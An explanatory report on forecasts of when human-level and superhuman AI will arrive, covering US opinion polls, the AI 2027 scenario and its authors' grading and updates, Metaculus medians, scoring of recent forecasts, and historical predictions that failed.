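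Our World in Data's *Robots smarter than humans now* (2026) reports the results of a survey in which YouGov has asked just over 1,000 US adults about robot intelligence twice a year since January 2021. Respondents can say that most robots are already more intelligent than humans, will be able to become more intelligent, or never will. But because the question is about robots, respondents may have different machines in mind, such as a chatbot, a factory arm or a vacuum cleaner.

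#### Round numbers

The 2018 result is not explained by respondents who answered 50% because they had no idea how likely the milestone was. People often do this, and it could make a milestone seem close, since a 50% answer for a date ten years away counts as a forecast that it will probably arrive by about then. But the average chance given for 2028 was 54%, so if 30% of respondents had answered 50% for lack of any opinion, the other 70% would have averaged about 56%. Leaving out the uninformed answers would make the public's forecast slightly earlier.

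Rounding may have had more effect where people named a number of years. The Sentience Institute's median was five years, but respondents could easily have said "five" to mean "fairly soon", so the difference between five years and seven means little.

#### Little experience of the strongest systems

Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found that 52% of 1,001 registered US voters surveyed in December 2025 used AI rarely or never. Voters under 30 were three times as likely to use it every month as those aged 65 and over. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, more than half of respondents aged 55 and over described their understanding of AI as basic.

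Limited experience with AI could explain both the early and the late dates. Someone who occasionally asks a chatbot a question gets a fluent answer on almost any subject, which may look like human-level intelligence. That person has probably never watched an AI agent spend hours on a programming project, so they have little reason to think AI will soon do a full day's work. In April 2026, even keen users had no access to Mythos Preview.

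The evidence for this explanation is weak. People with technical degrees gave later dates, which fits the explanation, but a degree is a poor measure of experience with current AI. In the panel's short-term forecasts, the public was only slightly below the experts, which counts against it. A better test would be to ask the same people how much they use AI agents, when they expect human-level AI, and when they expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks.

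### Whether AI is moving too fast

Polls about the pace of AI are much more common than polls about when human-level AI will arrive, and several followed calls by AI company leaders for a slowdown in autumn 2026. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports on an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, and adults under 30 were more worried about the pace than those aged 60 or older.

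The Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans what AI companies should do about the pace of AI development (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) describes a six-country poll for Politico in which respondents chose between pausing and continuing work on more powerful AI. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* and The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) report earlier polls on similar questions. The poll in Vox surveyed 1,001 Americans.

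| Poll | Date | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, US | August 2023 | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Axios Harris, US | May 2025 | 77% go slower and get it right, 23% go fast despite mistakes |
| Fox News, US | December 2025 | About 80% develop carefully, 20% advance rapidly |
| Public First for Politico, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the US | 13–15 September 2026 | 45–51% pause, 31–40% continue |
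| Quinnipiac, US | September 2026 | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, US | October 2026 | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The answers depend heavily on the choices offered. About half of Politico's respondents supported a pause when the only alternative was to carry on, but only 30% of Quinnipiac's wanted to stop when they could choose to slow down instead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov poll of 2,051 US adults on 16–18 September, found that people wanted AI development to slow down, yet most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China.

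People who say AI is developing "too fast" are comparing its pace with the pace they would like, not estimating how quickly it is improving. Roughly three quarters of Americans wanted slower or more careful development in 2023, when the leading model had a 50% time horizon of a few minutes. The share was about the same in 2026, after the leading model's horizon had grown more than 200-fold. The wording varied between polls, so a moderate change in opinion could have gone unnoticed, but these polls would be a very poor way to detect a change in the pace of AI.

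In 2023 polls, Public First asked more directly about the pace of recent AI progress. Among Americans, 42% said it had been faster than they expected and 6% said slower, compared with 38% and 8% in Britain. These answers can't show that progress sped up, because steady exponential growth also surprises people.

The autumn debate seems to have changed public opinion less than the headlines suggest. A September Quinnipiac University poll found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. In an October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 33% of respondents saw a high risk of human extinction from AI and 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs (*Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, The Pulse of NH). *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026)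 describes a study in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

People can hold such fears without expecting human-level AI soon, and the public expects AI to have less impact than experts do. On the Forecasting Research Institute's scale of technological impact by 2040, where electricity is an 8, the public's average rating in spring 2026 was 7.25, up only 0.07 in nine months, while the experts' average was 8.06. The public was also less optimistic, with 42% expecting AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts.

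## Dated forecasts and how past ones have scored

Forecasts for 2025 and 2026 can now be scored, unlike those for 2050. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published by the AI Futures Project, contains one of the most detailed sets of near-term forecasts. It described how AI might develop over the following few years and included figures for benchmark scores, revenue and computing power that readers could check later.

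In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research substantially, and AI passes the human level around the middle of the year. Superintelligence arrives by early 2028 and AI runs most of the economy by about 2029, according to co-author Scott Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

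Kokotajlo and his co-authors chose 2027 for "AI 2027" because they thought it the most likely single year. That can differ from a forecaster's median, the year by which they see an even chance. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the rest over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total first passes 50%. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing, and his co-authors had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

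People took the *AI 2027* scenario seriously partly because of an essay Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Alexander, who is not a neutral judge, calls the essay mostly right but lists three errors. Two events happened earlier than Kokotajlo predicted. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024, and AI first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen. The 2021 essay mostly extended existing trends, whereas the later part of *AI 2027* depends on AI research speeding itself up, so the essay's accuracy is little evidence that the later part will be right.

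### The authors' own grades

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what had happened. They graded each by its pace, so a change that took eight months instead of the predicted four would count as half speed. They put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, but they considered that a worse measure.

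The individual grades varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the scenario predicted an AI company would reach that value. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.

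The score for the forecast of METR's 80% time horizon depends on which version of the forecast is used. The horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace shown in the forecasters' published chart, which contained an error, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from their actual model.

A critic quoted in a discussion on Second Thoughts objects that the 65% grade mostly reflects benchmark scores and data-centre construction. AI Futures itself estimated that the speedup AI gave to AI research was only 17% of what it had predicted for that date. In reply, the AI Futures side points out that revenue later overtook the scenario's forecast. Both points are fair, but the scenario's dates depend mainly on the research speedup, so the 17% was the more worrying grade.

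Lifland and Kokotajlo also used their grade to re-date the takeoff, which takes place over 2027 in the scenario. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They moved that to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. In July 2026 they raised the grade to about 75%, which, without the adjustment for slower growth, would put the takeoff between about August 2027 and December 2028.

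### How the dates moved

In 2025 the group moved its forecasts to later dates, and in 2026 it moved them to much earlier ones. The table uses several milestones because the group changed the one it emphasised. An "automated coder" arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This milestone is easier to reach than the superhuman AI researcher.

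| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo's median 2028, co-authors' later |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All authors think 2027 likely |

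When the group published a new model at the end of 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave his own forecast as "around 2030". The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reported the change as a delay of about three years, with superintelligence now expected in 2034. The article overstated the change by comparing the new forecast with the scenario's most likely year. Kokotajlo's own median had moved by about two years.

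Three months later, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought the dates forward again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They had switched to METR's enlarged task suite and added new models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

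Those last two changes are large. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, and a working year is about 2,000 hours, so reaching one year takes nearly 11 doublings. At four months each, those doublings would take until autumn 2029. With the old settings, the same calculation gives autumn 2031. Both dates are later than Kokotajlo's medians, so his forecasts also relied on the doublings getting faster.

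The group was uneasy about depending so heavily on one chart. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) note that nobody knows which time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. In August they added two other ways of setting the requirement, AI company revenue and "coding uplift", or how much AI speeds up the companies' software engineers. They extrapolate the part of uplift above 1, so if engineers work at 1.5 times their old speed and the extra 0.5 doubles repeatedly, their speed rises to 2, 3, 5 and then 9 times the old one. The new methods barely changed the forecast dates but made the authors somewhat more confident.

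### The methods behind the November forecast

Lifland and colleagues published their next update on 10 November, five days after METR's report on Anthropic. They warned that they had written it quickly and might have made modelling errors. The table lists each of their methods and the date it gives for a superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
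| Extend staff estimates of their own speedup exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speedup from each index point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of the feedback loop | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations that match METR's finding | February 2027 |

The first method concerns research taste, the group's term for skill at choosing which experiments to run. It assumes progress continues at its recent rate without speeding up further. The earlier date ignores uncertainty about the model's settings, and the later one includes it. This row is perhaps the most informative because it doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion before the milestone. But it does depend on the recent rate being real and lasting, and on research taste continuing to improve along with the rest.

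The staff estimates give the latest date. Lifland and colleagues think an exponential may be too cautious here, but that employees may exaggerate their speedup. The third method uses ratings by Anthropic's own models of how much research is at each level of automation. Neither method allows for AI speeding up the research that produces better AI.

The fourth method is based on the inference that if AI's contribution to research rose from little to a lot while the capability index gained a limited number of points, each new point must have added more speed than the last. It extends this increase in speedup per point in a straight line. The resulting date is December 2027 if the staff's estimates are accurate, or July 2027 if AI gave no meaningful speedup a year ago.

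Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year if better software alone can keep progress accelerating, without more chips. Whether it can is the main point in dispute, so the result is better read as one scenario within a forecast.

#### Filtering the model

The last method uses the group's full model, which simulates many possible futures under different assumptions. For November, the group kept only the futures in which AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast. The group inferred this figure from METR's report, in which METR put the total speedup at about two times and guessed that AI caused some 80% of it. In those futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027.

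The date moved later when the simulated futures also had to show a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026. Most simulated futures that reach 1.7 in November climb more steeply, so requiring a moderate value in May removes many of the fastest.

METR's finding was far from what the model had predicted. In August, even the most aggressive version, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. The filtered forecast therefore relies on futures that the authors had considered very unlikely three months earlier. They looked for the mistake in both the model's settings and its structure but reached no firm conclusion.

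A surprise this large could also mean the measurement is wrong. Suppose METR had an 80% chance of reporting a doubling if AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more, and a 15% chance of reporting one by mistake if it was not. Someone who initially put the probability of such a speedup at 4% should then raise it to only about 18%. To reach even odds, they would have to believe the chance of a mistaken report was about 3%. METR would not have been surprised by a total speedup of 1.3, which on the same 80% reading means AI contributed a factor of only about 1.2.

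Taking 1.7 as the current speedup therefore meant mostly abandoning the old model rather than updating it. That may well be right, since the model had been too slow before and other evidence pointed the same way. But the filtered date of February 2027 depends on taking an uncertain estimate as fact, so it should carry less weight than the simpler extrapolations.

The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic. If Anthropic's recent gains came largely from catching up with rivals, or if its index overstates them, several of the forecast dates would move later.

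#### What the forecast assumes

Lifland and colleagues conclude that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. They assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown", but in the same post they urge companies and governments to create one. If developers paused for six months and the milestone then arrived in 2028, the forecast would not have failed. To score it, people will need to agree on what counts as a substantial slowdown, ideally before the end of 2027.

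In February, AI's contribution to research was far behind the group's own scenario, but by November, according to Lifland and colleagues, it was five months ahead. Both comparisons depend on estimates of a contribution that people outside the companies can barely observe, and the group had already lowered its estimate for early 2025 once.

### Christiano's odds and the sceptics' replies

Paul Christiano, who now heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback that made modern chatbots possible. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at "maybe" one in three if developers do not slow down. He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI.

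His argument draws on mathematics, where AI made a burst of discoveries in October 2026. In a lecture covered by BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued that this burst surpassed the previous decade and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He granted that machine learning is messier and more limited by computing power, but pointed out that companies are investing far more in automating it. He also saw no evidence that progress will slow in the next four years.

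The comparison shows that AI can go quickly from helping people in a field to outpacing them. How far this applies to AI research depends on the experiments. A computer can check a proof almost at once, but a new training method that looks good in a small test may fail in a large one, and running the large test takes time and chips.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". If there were no slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He thinks many of those changing their forecasts should have done so months earlier, when the companies were already describing the same speedup.

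#### Erdil's lower odds

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives the most explicit sceptical estimates. In a discussion with Kokotajlo that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil put the chance of a runaway improvement in software over the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil means a feedback loop in which AI uses a fixed stock of chips and data so much better that it makes perhaps ten years of progress in six months. He thinks the evidence is too weak for high confidence in one, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

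Their numbers are closer than they look, since moving from 15% to 55% takes evidence only about seven times as likely if Kokotajlo is right as if Erdil is. A year in which AI progress clearly sped up again could provide that evidence. Erdil also made checkable predictions for 2027. He expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, and AI that can control robots to do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at about human speed.

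#### Evidence from real tasks

Naam concedes that exponential growth would close even a 100-fold gap between forecast and real task lengths in about seven doublings. At four months per doubling, that would take 28 months, moving a forecast date of late 2027 to early 2030. A fixed gap therefore delays the milestone by a few years at most. The delay could be much longer if, as Naam also claims, real-task performance is growing more slowly than the forecasts assume.

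OpenAI's figures give him some support. According to Mother Jones, research OpenAI released in November used a measure similar to METR's main one and found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress. A forecast for the whole industry based on Anthropic alone may therefore be too early, though only one company has to reach the milestone.

Alexander's forecast also differed from his co-authors'. In June 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gave AI a 25% chance of being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He sided with Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's because he often agreed with Lifland in conversation, could not fully follow the argument that a shortage of computing power would not slow progress, and was wary of straying too far from outside opinion.

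### The Metaculus medians

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, combines the answers of well over a thousand people on two questions about general AI. At the end of August 2025, the median forecast for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 19 April 2027. By 26 July 2026, it had moved to 23 August 2028, according to Metaculus' list of AGI questions.

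The median may have moved later mostly because time passed without the system appearing, rather than because forecasters grew more doubtful. In August 2025, forecasters gave a 25% chance that the system would appear by 9 January 2026 and a 75% chance by 5 June 2030. It had not appeared by the January date. If forecasters had only removed the 25% that had expired, the new median would have been the old forecast's 62.5% point, around November 2028. The actual median was slightly earlier.

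The question also requires a single system to meet every condition, including playing the old video game Montezuma's Revenge. A commenter on the prediction market page *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against the milestone because of this requirement. A company has little reason to build such a system just to settle the question. When that market opened, the median Metaculus forecast was 18 October 2025. That date has passed, and the question has not been resolved.

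Metaculus' harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires an AI system to pass a difficult conversation test and have general robotic skills, such as assembling a model Ferrari, according to the blog Forecasting AI Futures. The median forecast was April 2033 in February 2026, and it had moved six months earlier, to October 2032, in the July list. Neither July figure reflects METR's report.

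### Who was too slow in 2025 and 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with results. The errors were mostly underestimates, although people often accuse AI forecasters of hype. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The table gives some of his comparisons. Most come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which Todd joined in August 2025.

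| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (difficult coding problems) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most panelists: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most panelists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
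| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most panelists about the first two benchmarks, but his forecasts were still far off. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a figure halfway between the old and new trends. He also didn't realize that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards.

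The largest miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027. OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems in September 2026, although mathematicians have not yet formally confirmed it. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted something similar in July 2025, and Gary Marcus had called the prediction "pure fantasy".

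The leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. By early 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted human-level AI within five years. Stretching that timeline in the same proportion gives a range of 2030 to 2040, though a rule based on six-month predictions may not hold over five years.

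The Forecasting Research Institute similarly says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its own panel is substantially underestimating progress.

#### Where forecasters were right or too fast

Todd's title overstates even his own data. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. Todd may also have been too optimistic in predicting revenue of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at about half that rate in the third quarter.

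Progress on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 was slower than forecasters expected. Lifland and Kokotajlo cite a survey in which respondents predicted a best score of 88% by the end of the year, but the actual figure was 81%. The same respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

The misses in Todd's table are not independent either. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, the time horizon and the open mathematics problem all involve work that a computer can check or that developers can train on heavily. One wrong belief about how well such training would work could explain all four. These misses are strong evidence that forecasters misjudged this kind of ability, but much weaker evidence that they misjudge AI in general.

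Earlier results leaned the other way. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* covers 259 older questions and uses the community's forecast a quarter of the way through each question's life. It found weak evidence that forecasters had expected more AI progress than occurred. Forecasters therefore don't always underestimate AI progress. They may do so when progress has just sped up, and overestimate it when progress has just slowed.

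### Early dates that failed

Most older forecasts for human-level AI have proved too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Decades after 1985, they still could not.

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, used a more careful method in 1988. He estimated how much computing power the human brain uses and extended the growth of computers until they matched it, which gave 2010 as the date for human-level AI. According to an account reproduced in *Katja Grace*, a page on a wiki about the blog Astral Codex Ten, computers reached his projection for 2010 two years early, and his estimate for the brain was within a factor of 100 of a modern one, but human-level AI did not arrive. The forecast failed because computing power alone was not enough.

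Cotra's 2020 forecast also compared the computing power needed to train AI with the human brain. According to Alexander's later review of her method, quoted in a LessWrong comment under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, she came close on spending and the price of computing power. But she assumed that better algorithms would raise efficiency by 30% a year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by about four and the second by more than 240. This error made her forecast too slow. Moravec had also extended the growth of hardware fairly accurately, but his error made his forecast too fast.

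In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were written, and experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. If the predicted date stays 20 years away for half a century, evidence is not affecting it much. Twenty years is also a convenient choice for forecasters, because it is soon enough to matter but too far off for anyone to check soon.

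These failures are a reason to be less confident in anyone's date, but they are weak evidence about whether today's dates are too early. Suppose 100 people in 1965 had given dates spread evenly over the next hundred years. By now about 61 of them would have been proved wrong, all because their dates were too early. A forecast can be proved too late only if human-level AI arrives before the forecast date, which hasn't happened yet. A list of failed predictions would therefore contain only dates that were too early, even if the forecasters as a group were unbiased.

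The recent short-range forecasts differ usefully from Simon's in that they could turn out wrong in either direction, and many did within a year or two.

### Whether slow benchmark forecasts imply slow AGI forecasts

Experts' timelines for human-level AI could be shortened by the factor by which they underestimated recent progress, but that factor varies with the measure used. In August 2025 Todd expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, about five years later. They reached 94% in 13 months, so progress was four or five times as fast as he expected. Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic passed the superforecasters' figure in about 11 months instead of 16, or one and a half times as fast.

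The institute's experts gave a conditional median date of 2050, a wait of 24 years. Dividing that wait by one and a half gives 2042, and dividing it by four and a half gives 2031. If the right comparison is with economic output and jobs, where most forecasters were correct, the date stays at 2050. Past errors support an earlier date, but they don't show whether it should move by a few years or two decades.

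The milestone covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so its timing depends on the abilities that improve slowest. FrontierMath measures one of the fastest-improving abilities, so the forecast error on FrontierMath is a poor guide to how much to correct the milestone's date.

A superhuman AI researcher needs a narrower set of abilities than an AI that can do all office work, and coding and mathematics make up much of that set. Forecasters' errors on coding and mathematics benchmarks are therefore a better reason to bring forward forecasts of automated AI research than forecasts of fully automated office work. Research judgment is still an open question, because it has no long benchmark record and so no past forecasts to score. Cotra also underestimated how fast researchers would find better algorithms even without much help from AI.

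If AI systems become superhuman researchers, they might quickly remove the weaknesses that hold AI back elsewhere, which would shrink the gap between the two milestones. Kokotajlo expects this. Alexander thought it would probably take longer, and in June gave even odds that at least ten years would pass between AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. Forecasts of adoption have recently been much more accurate than forecasts of mathematics scores, but they predate any AI that could manage its own introduction into companies.
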